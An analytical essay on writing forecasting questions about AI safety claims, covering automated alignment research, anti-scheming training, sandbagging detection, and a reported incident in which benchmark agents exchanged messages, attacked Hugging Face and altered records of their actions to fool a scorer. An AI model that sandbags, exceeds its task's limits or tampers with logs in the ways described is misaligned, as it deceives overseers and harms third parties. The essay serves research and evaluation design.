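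The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of methods and let it look up earlier papers. It then picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the winner with the methods listed in either order. Guessing at random separately for each order would succeed only 25% of the time, so 52% may reflect some knowledge.

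Five specialists voted on each of 45 pairs of methods from research on language models. The majority was right in 22 cases (48.9%), no better than chance, while the fine-tuned system was right in 29 (64.4%). The system also got 21 of 33 pairs right (63.6%) when one of the methods was an unpublished idea. That is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well on those 33 pairs about 8% of the time.

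This format suits claims that compare methods, but it is less useful for judging whether a method is good enough to rely on. If one method cuts a model's deception rate from 40% to 39% and the other cuts it to 38%, the second wins, but the model still deceives people almost as often as before. Counting benchmarks also ignores the size of each win. A method could win overall by beating the other by one point on two benchmarks, despite losing by 30 on the third.

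*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models that need relatively little compute can match or beat frontier models at a similar task. The researchers copied its data from leaderboards on paperswithcode.com shortly before the site closed. A forecasting question that was still open at that point and named the site as its resolution source would have needed a fallback.

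### What "mitigated" meant for ten failures

Chen also led a study of whether AI agents can invent training methods that reduce known alignment failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work for up to 48 hours on each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The agents tried their methods on open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and received scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed:

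closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes three gaps by 80%, 80% and 5% has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%.

The best methods improved on the original models for all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These results support the claim that the methods reduce these failures on tests, but "mitigated" covers very different amounts of improvement. On sycophancy, two runs of the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap. On deception, the paper gives 82% for the best method, while Anthropic's summary gives 85% for the automated researchers and 20% for the human ones. Anyone writing a question with a threshold of 85% would have to specify which figure counts.

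The versions of the study also differ in how strongly they state the claim. The version on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and says the winning methods preserve general capability. The other version replaces "reliably" with a limit to well-characterized failures and says the methods largely preserve capability. The second wording fits the results better. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, including deception and jailbreaks. These methods passed the capability check because it used too few examples to rule out chance as the cause of a drop that size.

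The choice of benchmark matters even more. One team working on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model processes) received scores on only one benchmark, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On the two other benchmarks used for prompt injection, the method closed 2.0% of the gap and −11.9%, which means it made the model worse on the second. A question that named only the first benchmark would have resolved yes for a method that did not generalize.

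Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that the winning scores are also too high on average, because each is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and measurement error had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points above the true value. The same bias affects the comparison with people, in which the agents' best methods beat 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers who could not revise them after seeing results. A fairer pairwise question would give both sides the same number of attempts and decide the winner on new test examples.

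### Three questions about robustness

The study did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Its tests of unfamiliar attacks and larger models were more encouraging, but none involved people trying to defeat a particular method, and the larger models were far from the frontier. The three questions below cover these gaps. An outside research group would retrain the winning methods from the published code, using five new random seeds for each. All the questions are void if the group does not publish its results by 31 December 2027.

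| Robust to | Test | Resolves yes if | Also void if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | The group applies the deception method to Gemma-2-2B, then trains the model on coding and mathematics until its score on those tasks rises by 5 points | At least 50% of the method's gain on the unseen deception benchmark remains | The gain was under 10 points to begin with |
| New attacks | People who did not develop the jailbreak method spend 40 hours attacking Phi-4-mini with it and 40 hours attacking the original, then try their best attacks on 200 new harmful requests | Attacks succeed at most half as often as on the original, and the model answers at least 95% as many harmless requests | Attacks on the original succeed less than 30% of the time |
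| A stronger model | The group applies the deception method, with the same recipe, to the open-weight model with the highest ECI score on the opening date | It closes at least half as much of the gap on the unseen benchmark as it does on Gemma-2-2B | The stronger model already scores above 0.90, or the method closes under 20% of the gap on Gemma-2-2B |

For the question about further training, the group also needs to give the same coding and mathematics training to copies of Gemma without the deception method. Suppose the original model scores 0.40 for honesty and the method raises this to 0.85, a gain of 0.45. After the further training, the treated model scores 0.70 and the untreated one 0.45. The method's remaining gain is 0.25, so

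retained = 0.25 / 0.45 ≈ 56%,

and the question resolves yes. Comparing 0.70 with the original 0.40 would give 67%, which wrongly credits the method with an improvement that came from the later training.

The attack question includes harmless requests because a model can resist every jailbreak by refusing every request. In the study, some methods that did very well on a single jailbreak benchmark failed a separate check for excessive refusal. The worst model answered only 6% of harmless requests, and the minimum to pass was 58%.

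The main danger with a stronger model is that it already does well on the benchmark. If its original score is 0.92, the remaining gap is 0.08, and a chance improvement of 0.02 would appear to close 25% of it, compared with 4% if the original score were 0.50. Chen, Wen and Kirchner avoided this by choosing only models with an original score below 0.90, and the void rule does the same.

The question tests whether a method found on a weak model works on a strong one. A different claim is that automated researchers can find a new method for a strong model. In an early test of that claim, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data raised the unfinished model's alignment score to 65%, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve scores on the same kind of Petri audit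 that produced this result, so a question about this claim should use a test that the automated researcher has never seen.

Instruction-following should have its own question, such as whether each method lowers the instruction-following score by no more than five points. The deception and jailbreak methods have already lowered it by more than that on the small models. If the robustness questions included this limit, they would probably resolve no even if the protection against deception and jailbreaks held up perfectly.

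## Worked case: claims about scheming

Researchers can test a model for deception before and after training, but a model that schemes may behave well whenever it expects a test. Claims such as "frontier models will scheme" therefore often become questions about whether anyone will report a case. One example is *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging by 2027?*, the first in a list of 36 AI questions that a language model appears to have written. The question covers only sandbagging, a kind of scheming in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide an ability, for instance so that its developer will consider it safe to release.

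The list is a file on Google's cloud storage, with no publisher's name at its start or end. Each question comes with ten smaller research questions, a format that resembles FutureSearch's. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* reports that researching three to five subquestions first improved a model's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. But the format doesn't show who wrote the list, because other people also build on FutureSearch's tools. Hillebrandt's *Paper-to-Forecast* (2026) describes a system that uses them to turn research papers into forecasting questions and post some on Manifold. The list's criteria don't name a resolver either, so forecasters have nobody to ask about an unclear clause.

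### Who may confirm a case, and what counts as one

The question's title mentions only a lab and "by 2027", but the criteria also accept auditors and run until 31 December 2027. The eligible developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta AI and xAI. The auditors are METR, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute. The US government renamed the last one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, so the list was already out of date when the question opened in February 2026.

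A closed list makes the answer easier to predict, but it excludes evidence from anyone not on it. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and identified 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which is not on the list, so none of their cases could resolve the question.

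Many of those cases would not be scheming by the paper's own definition, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. "Scheming-related" also covers misaligned behaviour that the model did not hide, and an incident needed only five out of nine points on the paper's scoring scale. If the question had accepted any research organisation and any scheming-related behaviour, hundreds of incidents within six months could each have resolved it yes.

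To confirm a case, the source must state explicitly that the model did worse than it could have and that the source judged this intentional or strategic. A report that calls its results "consistent with" sandbagging might fall just short of this demanding standard. The criteria also accept private confirmation without specifying who must receive it, so the question could resolve yes because of an email that forecasters never see.

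The hardest clause concerns behaviour that a test provokes. A case doesn't count if the evaluator told the model to underperform or to simulate a scenario in which a high score has bad consequences. But evaluators can create such a scenario without telling the model to simulate anything. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe an experiment in which models did worse when a high score would make developers less likely to deploy them. Nobody told the models to fail, so one resolver might accept the result as unprompted, while another might exclude it because the evaluators supplied the reason to fail.

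A question writer can settle this by choosing between two claims. If the claim is that models will sandbag when they have a reason to, the resolution criteria should count any test in which the model isn't told to score low. If the claim is that models will sandbag spontaneously, the criteria should exclude every test in which the evaluators gave the model a reason to sandbag.

### A low rate from models that recognise tests

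In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a proxy for scheming. They used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts, and tested the trained models on 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, comprising more than 180 environments.

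The training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. This result appears twice in the list containing the sandbagging question, once as a fall in "covert actions" and once as a fall in "scheming propensity". The second description goes beyond what was measured, because the trained models were also more aware of being tested. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness makes covert actions less common, and could not rule out that the increased awareness explained part of the improvement.

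If recognising a test stopped every covert action, and the training only made the model recognise tests more often, the trained model would have to recognise at least 97% of the tests in which it would otherwise have acted covertly to account for the whole drop. That seems a lot to attribute to awareness alone, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought. A partial effect is much more plausible. Under the same assumptions, a rise in recognition from 20% to 60% would halve the rate of covert action.

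Awareness of being tested can also raise the scheming rate. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests that vary an agent's goals, the pressure on it and the amount of oversight, warns that a model may become more sensitive to cues that resemble a safety test. The paper also warns against using its scheming rates as estimates for deployment, since the scenarios are designed to elicit scheming. A question about a rate on such tests should therefore mention the tests in its title.

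### An incident that nobody designed as a test of scheming

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way, which left many agents with tasks they could not complete honestly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

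Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. They judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the program that would score their work, rather than to steal answers. An AI classifier labelled 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time as interested in the scorer. It labelled this as the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or other agents' work as the main motive for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

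The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. At least 20% also showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small alterations. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering with these records was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. They wrongly believed the scorer would read the records.

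Whether this was scheming depends on the definition. The agents broke rules and tried to hide it, which fits Shaffer Shane and colleagues' definition if deceiving an automated scorer counts as evading human oversight. But OpenAI had given them the goal of passing the benchmark, so a critic could argue that only their methods were misaligned. One of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A commenter on a copy of the post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that hiding information can help with that. The investigator and the commenter could agree about every event in METR's report and still resolve a question about scheming differently.

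The table applies five wordings to the study and the incident, as if both had happened while the questions were open.

| What a developer or auditor must report | Anti-scheming study | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| A released model sandbagged without instructions to do so | Disputed, because the tests supplied reasons to do badly | Almost certainly no, because the agents wanted higher scores |
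| A model broke a rule and tried to hide it from a person or a program | Yes | Yes |
| A model tried to deceive a real person | No, if the people in the tests were simulated | Disputed |
| A model knowingly exceeded its authority outside a test meant to provoke this | No | Yes |
| A model schemed against its developer | Disputed | Disputed |

The incident is disputed under the third wording because of a footnote to METR's report. An agent wrote an innocent-looking description for a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository, and METR calls this deceptive. Anyone reading that description would have been at Hugging Face, not OpenAI, and nobody knows whether the agent had a human reader in mind.

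Someone could challenge even the "almost certainly no", because some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which resembles deliberate underperformance for a hidden purpose. However, the criteria require the model to be hiding an ability, and several of these agents believed their own tasks were already lost. Most were also copies of an unreleased model, and the question excludes unreleased models.

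The incident shows another way in which "unprompted" is ambiguous. Agents received requests from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. The sandbagging question excludes behaviour that an evaluator or user asked for, but doesn't mention requests from another AI agent.

### Writing a no that carries information

The sandbagging question is whether any case exists, so one confirmed case resolves it yes, however rare the behaviour is. A no could mean that no model sandbagged, that one did and concealed it, or that nobody searched well enough. A forecaster can correctly predict a no without anyone learning which of these happened.

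In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had "yet to detect unprompted sandbagging" after analysing more than 2,700 transcripts. How reassuring this is depends on how likely its search was to catch a real case. According to the background to the sandbagging question, the Institute found that methods that rely on outputs and chains of thought were largely ineffective. Probes of internal activity were more promising, but did much worse on larger models and complex tasks.

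If a model sandbags in a share *r* of transcripts, and a search catches a share *d* of those cases, the probability of finding none in *n* independent transcripts is

P(none found) = (1 − *rd*)ⁿ.

The highest value of *r* that leaves at least a 5% chance of finding nothing is about 3 / (*nd*). The next table uses 2,700 transcripts and invented detection rates. Its last column is for a reader who starts out giving a 30% chance that the model sandbags in 1% of transcripts and a 70% chance that it never does.

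| Detection rate | Highest plausible rate of sandbagging | Reader's belief after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.11% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.22% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 11% | 25% |

If the detection rate is 1%, reading 2,700 transcripts barely changes the reader's estimate of how common scheming is. If the detection rate is unknown, the number of transcripts alone doesn't put a useful limit on how common it could be.

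Searchers can estimate their detection rate by planting known cases. Suppose they mix in 20 transcripts from models trained to sandbag, and they catch eight of them, or 40%. If they find no real cases in 2,700 transcripts, the highest plausible rate of sandbagging is about 0.28%. But with only 20 planted cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 19%, which would raise the highest plausible rate of sandbagging to 0.58%.

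The planted cases may also be easier to catch than real ones. The Institute trained some models to underperform unless they received a password, and cautioned that such models may not reason or act like genuinely deceptive ones. Probes trained on models that were told to sandbag may be detecting the instruction rather than the sandbagging. Criteria for an informative no should therefore require searchers to publish how many transcripts they examined, how they chose them, what kinds of cases they planted and how many of those they caught.

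*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, which would standardise which conclusions different audits can support. A question writer could require a minimum level in the resolution criteria, but would still need a detection rate for the particular behaviour.

### Four questions about one model

The questions below concern the first flagship model that OpenAI releases in 2027. In all of them, a "covert violation" is an action that the model's instructions prohibit and that the model then tries to hide, for example with a false report or an altered record. The violation counts whether the model is trying to fool a person or a program. It also counts if another AI agent requested it, but not if the evaluator or user did. Sandbagging would need separate questions, because a model's instructions rarely prohibit wrong answers.

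The evidence must appear within 180 days of the model's release. All four questions are void if OpenAI releases no flagship model in 2027.

| Question | Evidence | Resolves yes if | Also void if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate on a named suite | An outside group runs SchemeArena at least 2,000 times | At least 1% of runs contain a covert violation | The group does not finish |
| Developer's finding | OpenAI's system card and other signed publications | OpenAI reports a covert violation outside any test meant to provoke one | Never; silence resolves no |
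| Outside investigation | An organisation that OpenAI does not pay searches 10,000 random transcripts of the model's use inside the company | It confirms at least one covert violation | Its method catches fewer than 50 of 100 planted cases in a trial before the search, or it cannot finish |
| Panel's judgement | Five named researchers, two of whom have publicly doubted evidence of scheming, read up to 20 of the strongest cases from the other questions | At least four agree that a case shows the model pursuing a goal of its own, rather than trying too hard to complete its task | There are no cases to read |

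The 1% threshold lies between o3's two rates in the anti-scheming study, but those rates came from different tests. Before the suite question opens, the group should run SchemeArena on GPT-6 Astra and change the threshold if 1% would make the answer obvious. It should also publish how often each model mentions being tested, since a low scheming rate is weaker evidence if the new model mentions it much more often than Astra does.

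The outside investigation is the only one of the four designed so that a "no" answer is informative. If the method catches half of all real cases and finds none in 10,000 transcripts, the model's rate of covert violations in internal use is probably below 0.06%. The trial with planted cases comes first so that nobody can use a poor detection rate as a reason to throw out a result they dislike.

An investigation after an incident would be less suitable, because a single incident can't give the rate in ordinary use. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to establish whether agents actively deceived people and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour.

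Like embedded evaluators, the investigators need a written right to publish their counts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report on the attack. METR said that, apart from any removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, still considered the terms far too restrictive and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

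Yes on all four questions would be strong evidence that the model schemes, though the panel's answer would add less than the others because it concerns the same cases. If the first three resolve no, the panel may still have cases to read, because the suite question resolves no even if 19 of 2,000 runs contain a covert violation. The investigation would then put an upper limit on how common covert violations could be in internal use, but it might have missed some that the model concealed even in its chain of thought.

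A yes on the suite and a no from the investigation would suggest the model acts covertly under pressure but rarely or never in ordinary work. The reverse would be more worrying, because the model may have recognised the suite as a test. If the investigators confirm a case and OpenAI reports none, OpenAI may have missed it, withheld it or interpreted it differently. The investigators could help distinguish these explanations by publishing the date they told OpenAI.

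The panel question could also resolve no after the other three have resolved yes. In that case, people would agree that the model broke rules and hid it, but not that it had a goal of its own. Evidence like that from the Hugging Face attack could easily lead to this result, since the agents' interest in the scorer fits both a hidden goal and an excessive effort to pass. Researchers could investigate further by giving copies of the model the same impossible tasks and telling them that nobody will score the results. If the violations stopped, an excessive effort to pass would be the more likely explanation.

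## What is lost when a claim becomes a question

People could still disagree about whether OpenAI's 2027 model schemes even if all four questions about it resolved without dispute. Forecasters can predict the number of covert violations, but "scheming" means more than that number. Most claims lose some meaning when they are turned into questions, and a reader who knows what is missing can sometimes allow for it.

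### A line that turns partial success into a no

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, opened a market on whether researchers will fully understand a model by 2028. He wanted to know whether people think this is a good research direction. One commenter doubted that anyone would meet the target but expected the work to help anyway. For example, the commenter thought rigorous study of small systems could show which of the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders, about how a model organises its internal activity, are right. Gao replied that a prediction market needs a "bright red line" somewhere, and encouraged the commenter to open a market on what they cared about.

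The commenter, who had no interest in markets, objected that people who think full understanding is out of reach often treat this as a reason to give up on rigorous interpretability. They had thought Gao was using the market to make that argument.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that the potential benefits justify trying to fully understand neural networks, even though this may be impossible and "full understanding" has no watertight definition. He also describes progress that wouldn't count toward the market's resolution. A 2022 study explained one simple behaviour using more than two dozen attention heads, with over 1,500 channels in total. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is imperfect because his team trains new models that are easier to interpret, while the earlier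 study explained an existing one.

Suppose a funder values full understanding at 100 units and useful partial progress at 10, and gives them probabilities of 5% and 50%. The expected value is 0.05 × 100 + 0.50 × 10 = 10 units. Half of it comes from partial progress, which would resolve a market on full understanding as no, so a price of 5% would be a poor guide to whether the research deserves money.

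Gao gives the best reply, which is that people can draw other lines. Manifold's *By 2028 will we be able to identify distinct submodules/algorithms within LLMs?* has one that is much easier to reach. It requires researchers to extract a part of a language model that performs an understandable task, such as sorting, and show that the model uses it. For instance, if they alter that part to sort backwards, the model should return its lists in reverse order. Gao suggests measures that could serve as more lines, including a version of the simulation test described earlier for GPT-2. By his account, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, so even a small positive score would be notable.

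Gao also had to decide how his criterion applied to situations he hadn't considered. A trader asked whether the market would resolve yes if a misaligned AI took over and then solved interpretability for itself. Gao answered that work done largely by AI assistants would count, but that after a takeover he would void the market, or perhaps resolve it no. He also leaned towards voiding it if people solved alignment by other means and solved interpretability only afterwards. These rulings follow from his purpose of judging a research agenda, but they also change what the price means, because traders can ignore futures in which alignment turned out not to need interpretability.

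### Votes and citations as a measure of good research

Claims about the usefulness of research lose even more. In autumn 2025, the AI safety startup Geodesic used prediction markets to choose student projects for MARS, a mentoring programme in Cambridge. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* is named after futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal to let markets predict the result of each possible action and then take the action with the best forecast. There were nine proposals in three groups. Geodesic planned to run the best-rated project from each group and reverse all trades on the others.

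Traders forecast five outcomes for each proposal, and Geodesic ranked the proposals by the average of the five probabilities. The table lists the outcomes and the latest possible deadline for each, counting from the programme's start on 1 December 2025. The last two columns give invented forecasts for two projects.

| Outcome | Latest date | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A LessWrong post within six months, with at least 50 upvotes in its first month | 1 July 2026 | 60% | 60% |
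| At least 150 upvotes in that month, void if the first outcome fails | 1 July 2026 | 20% | 20% |
| A paper on the preprint site arXiv within nine months | 1 September 2026 | 90% | 40% |
| Acceptance at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS within six months of upload, void without a paper | 1 March 2027 | 30% | 60% |
| At least ten citations within a year of upload, void without a paper | 1 September 2027 | 40% | 70% |
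| Average | | 48% | 50% |

Project B wins because of the void rules, although A is more likely to produce an accepted paper (0.9 × 0.3 = 27%, against 24% for B) and a well-cited one (36% against 28%). B's low chance of producing a paper counts against it only once, because its acceptance and citation forecasts are conditional on the paper existing. If Geodesic multiplied each conditional forecast by the chance that its condition holds before averaging, A would win by 45% to 33%.

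The conference outcome also depends on when a team finishes its paper. A team that finishes in June has just missed the usual NeurIPS deadline in May. ICLR normally announces its decisions in January, more than six months after the upload, so the outcome could resolve no even if ICLR accepted the paper.

One reader objected that if markets based on LessWrong votes became common, researchers would have a reason to exploit the site's voting and moderation to raise their scores. The reader cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The organisers replied that votes were only a measure here, because mentors and students gained nothing from them beyond the usual benefits of a popular post. They were choosing from very few ideas, and used several metrics so that none would dominate. They promised to void any market that someone seriously manipulated.

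That is a good answer about cheating, but choosing the project with the highest forecast favours ideas that suit the metric even if everyone behaves honestly. Suppose votes and true value have a correlation of 0.5 across proposals. The proposal with the most votes out of four would be about 1.0 standard deviations above average in votes and 0.5 in value. Out of a thousand, it would be about 3.2 above average in votes but only 1.6 in value. This gap is small in an experiment like Geodesic's but would grow if a large funder copied the method. The organisers accept that wide use would need better metrics.

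Which research gets rewarded depends on the metric. Manifold's *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get* is about revenue from mechanistic interpretability in 2028. Traders gave a 64% chance that it would be at least $10 million. A company could earn that by helping customers debug their chatbots, without fully understanding any model or making dangerous systems safer. A careful negative result that saved other researchers a year of work might earn nothing and attract few votes.

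### Aligned with what, and decided when

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that bad outcomes can't show that a system was misaligned, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. People can also reconstruct their intentions after the event, so almost any harm can pass for unintended. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the standards of the time, it would have seemed aligned. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, anyone who judged alignment by consequences would have to call that system misaligned.

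This is a serious problem for a question like "Will a misaligned AI cause a disaster before 2035?", since the resolver would be tempted to infer the misalignment from the disaster. Großmann compares alignment with negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time, and concludes that the target must be fixed in advance. A defender of forecasting can accept the argument and use this remedy, because good resolution criteria fix the target in advance. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents went beyond the limits of their task whether or not they did any damage, so a resolver could have classified their behaviour without weighing its consequences.

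A question that measures alignment with one target leaves out the others. Großmann draws on a distinction between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, and a model might follow its instructions perfectly while acting against the user's interests. The target may also change over time. Großmann suggests that widespread use of AI could gradually make people more willing to let AI systems act on their own, so the systems would change the standard people judge them by. A ten-year question can keep the 2026 standard, which may no longer matter to anyone by the end, or use the 2036 standard, which forecasters would then have to predict.

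Großmann also doubts that good behaviour in individual systems leads to good behaviour in a group. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Groups of agents met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. A question about single models would not cover this group result, though a writer could ask a separate question about groups. Großmann notes that such studies don't establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

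Finally, he cites a proof that a finite number of observations can't, in general, certify that a system will behave well on an unlimited range of inputs. "This model is aligned in all circumstances" can therefore never resolve yes on test results. Forecasting questions can still be useful because they only have to provide evidence, but a model can get a favourable answer and still fail many times. A model that goes out of scope in 1% of runs would probably pass the repaired question about staying in scope, but it would go out of scope 100,000 times in ten million similar tasks.

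Some disputes about meaning will persist however carefully a question is worded. On Manifold's question *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a trader predicted that people would argue over which listed outcome had occurred when none had, because the systems would be neither quite general AI nor quite aligned.

### Paying people to read the rules

The owner of an AI agent that trades on Manifold posted the agent's explanation of its profits. According to the explanation, most of them come from taking the rules literally. Human traders often bet on the general idea of a question, while the agent checks which combination of title, source, resolver and deadline will produce a yes. The explanation also attributes profits to repeatedly checking dull markets, such as one on a bill that hasn't moved for 15 months and has six days left. A model's account of its own method may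 be unfaithful, and the owner had to write many rules to prevent bad trades, but the strategy makes sense for anyone who wants to make money. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* describes other ways to profit without forecasting much, such as reading the news quickly when a market stays open after the answer is public.

Literal reading makes a price a better guide to how the question will resolve, but a worse guide to the claim if the question is misaligned in Gil's sense. For an event that the writer has in mind,

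P(yes) = P(event) × P(yes given the event) + P(no event) × P(yes given no event).

Suppose the event has a 30% chance of happening. If it happens, there is a 20% chance that the evidence won't meet the question's criteria. If it doesn't, there is a 10% chance that something else will meet them. An accurate market price is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, which is close to the event's probability only because the two errors nearly cancel out. If the question writer then posts a comment that rules out the false yes, the price should fall to 0.24, and someone watching only the chart might think the event had become less likely.

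Under looser resolution rules, forecasters gain less by reading a question literally, but the looseness may also drive some of them away. In the Manifold market *Will AGI be interpretable due to CoT and reflection and similar methods?*, the creator planned to follow expert opinion and expected the answer to be evident if it was yes. One trader refused to bet more than a token amount because the criterion was subjective and the creator was also betting. A commenter added that people can't agree in any detail on what interpretability means.

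People who read wording literally are ideal for resolving a question against mock outcomes before it opens, when the gaps they find are still easy to fix. After it opens, a dated list of every clarification lets readers check whether a jump in the market price followed a change in the rules.

### Working back from a price to the claim

Even a perfectly worded question gives the probability of an event, and a reader usually wants the probability of the claim. Let *t* be the chance of a yes if the claim is true, *f* the chance of a yes if it is false, and *b* the belief in the claim. The price should be

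*m* = *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*, so *b* = (*m* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

If a question is 80% likely to resolve yes when the claim is true and 40% likely when it is false, a price of 0.52 implies that the claim has a probability of (0.52 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.30. A reader who took the price as the claim's probability would think the claim slightly more likely to be true than false. The next table shows how much this probability depends on the two likelihoods.

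| Yes if claim true | Yes if claim false | Belief implied by 0.52 | Belief implied by 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 30% | 1.10 | 1.25 |

Two traders could both consider 0.52 a fair price even if one gives the claim a 60% chance and the other 7%. They would have no reason to trade with each other, and the chart would not show their disagreement. The beliefs in the last row are impossible, because anyone who accepted those likelihoods would think a yes at most 50% likely. A reader who gets such a result should suspect that traders have different likelihoods in mind, or that something else is affecting the price, such as the wording or a long wait for payment.

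Small errors in the price also become larger errors in the implied belief. With likelihoods of 80% and 40%, each point in the price changes the implied belief by 2.5 points. For the earlier question about whether a developer would report an improvement on a test of its own choosing, the likelihoods were 80% and 75%, so each point in the price would change the belief by 20 points, and hardly any market is accurate enough for the result to be useful.

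A claim can be fairly likely even when the market price is low. Manifold's *Will we find out by 2026 that OpenAI abandoned an attempt* was about a failed attempt to train GPT-5. One trader pointed out that people probably wouldn't find out even if OpenAI had abandoned one. Suppose the question had a 10% chance of resolving yes if OpenAI had abandoned an attempt, and a 1% chance if it hadn't, because of a mistaken report or confusion over which model counted as GPT-5. A price of 5% would then imply a probability of (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.10 − 0.01), or about 44%, that OpenAI had abandoned one. Many questions about scheming also depend on whether people would find out.

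The calculation is most useful when the writer publishes estimates of *t* and *f* with the question and invites forecasters to give their own. The writer can also ask forecasters how likely the claim is to be true. Nobody can score that answer, but comparing it with the belief implied by their forecast will show whether they have thought about how the claim and the question are connected.

### Other ways to ask

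Asking several questions with different weaknesses recovers some of what a single question leaves out. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 30% probability, and each of two questions has an 80% chance of resolving yes if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. One yes raises the probability to 46%. A second yes raises it to 63% if the two answers are independent given whether the claim is true, but adds nothing if it merely repeats the first. Votes, citations and revenue could all rise because interpretability had become fashionable, so Geodesic's metrics and the revenue market might add less to one another than they seem to. Measures that can fail for different reasons, such as a multiple-choice test and an audit of long conversations, make a better combination.

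A panel can keep the claim's original word, but whoever judges may have to rule on a very wide range of cases. In the comments on Yudkowsky's Manifold market about discoveries inside language models, one trader argued that a language model gives cognitive scientists a reproducible system to compare with their theories of the brain, and asked why that didn't count. Panels suit claims whose meaning most experts recognise but can't easily write down. They work poorly when experts disagree about the concept, because the answer then depends on who is on the panel.

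Written reasons can preserve much more of a claim than a number can. A forecaster might explain that they see a 3% chance of full understanding of a model by 2028 but would still fund the research, and describe the partial results that would change their mind. Such explanations take time to write and read, and nobody can average them or give them a Brier score. Someone can grade them later, but that brings back the room for interpretation that resolution criteria remove. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades the predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays on the path to advanced AI. It gives "On track" to his prediction that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026, citing scores of about 83% on a benchmark of knowledge work and 80% on one of coding. A grader who wanted evidence from actual workplaces might have disagreed. The scorecard also acknowledges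 that a choice about how to grade affected its only "Wrong" verdict. Written reasons therefore work best beside a scored forecast, where they can explain what the number leaves out.

### Claims to leave as arguments

Some claims are better left as arguments. One sign is that supporters and critics expect the same things to happen within any useful horizon, so *t* and *f* are nearly equal for every question they can think of. Another is that they can't agree even roughly on *t* and *f*, so each side will interpret the answer as support for its own view. Disagreements about values are also unsuitable for forecasting questions. Forecasters could predict which principles a developer will adopt or what a survey will find, but neither result would show what an AI system ought to be aligned with.

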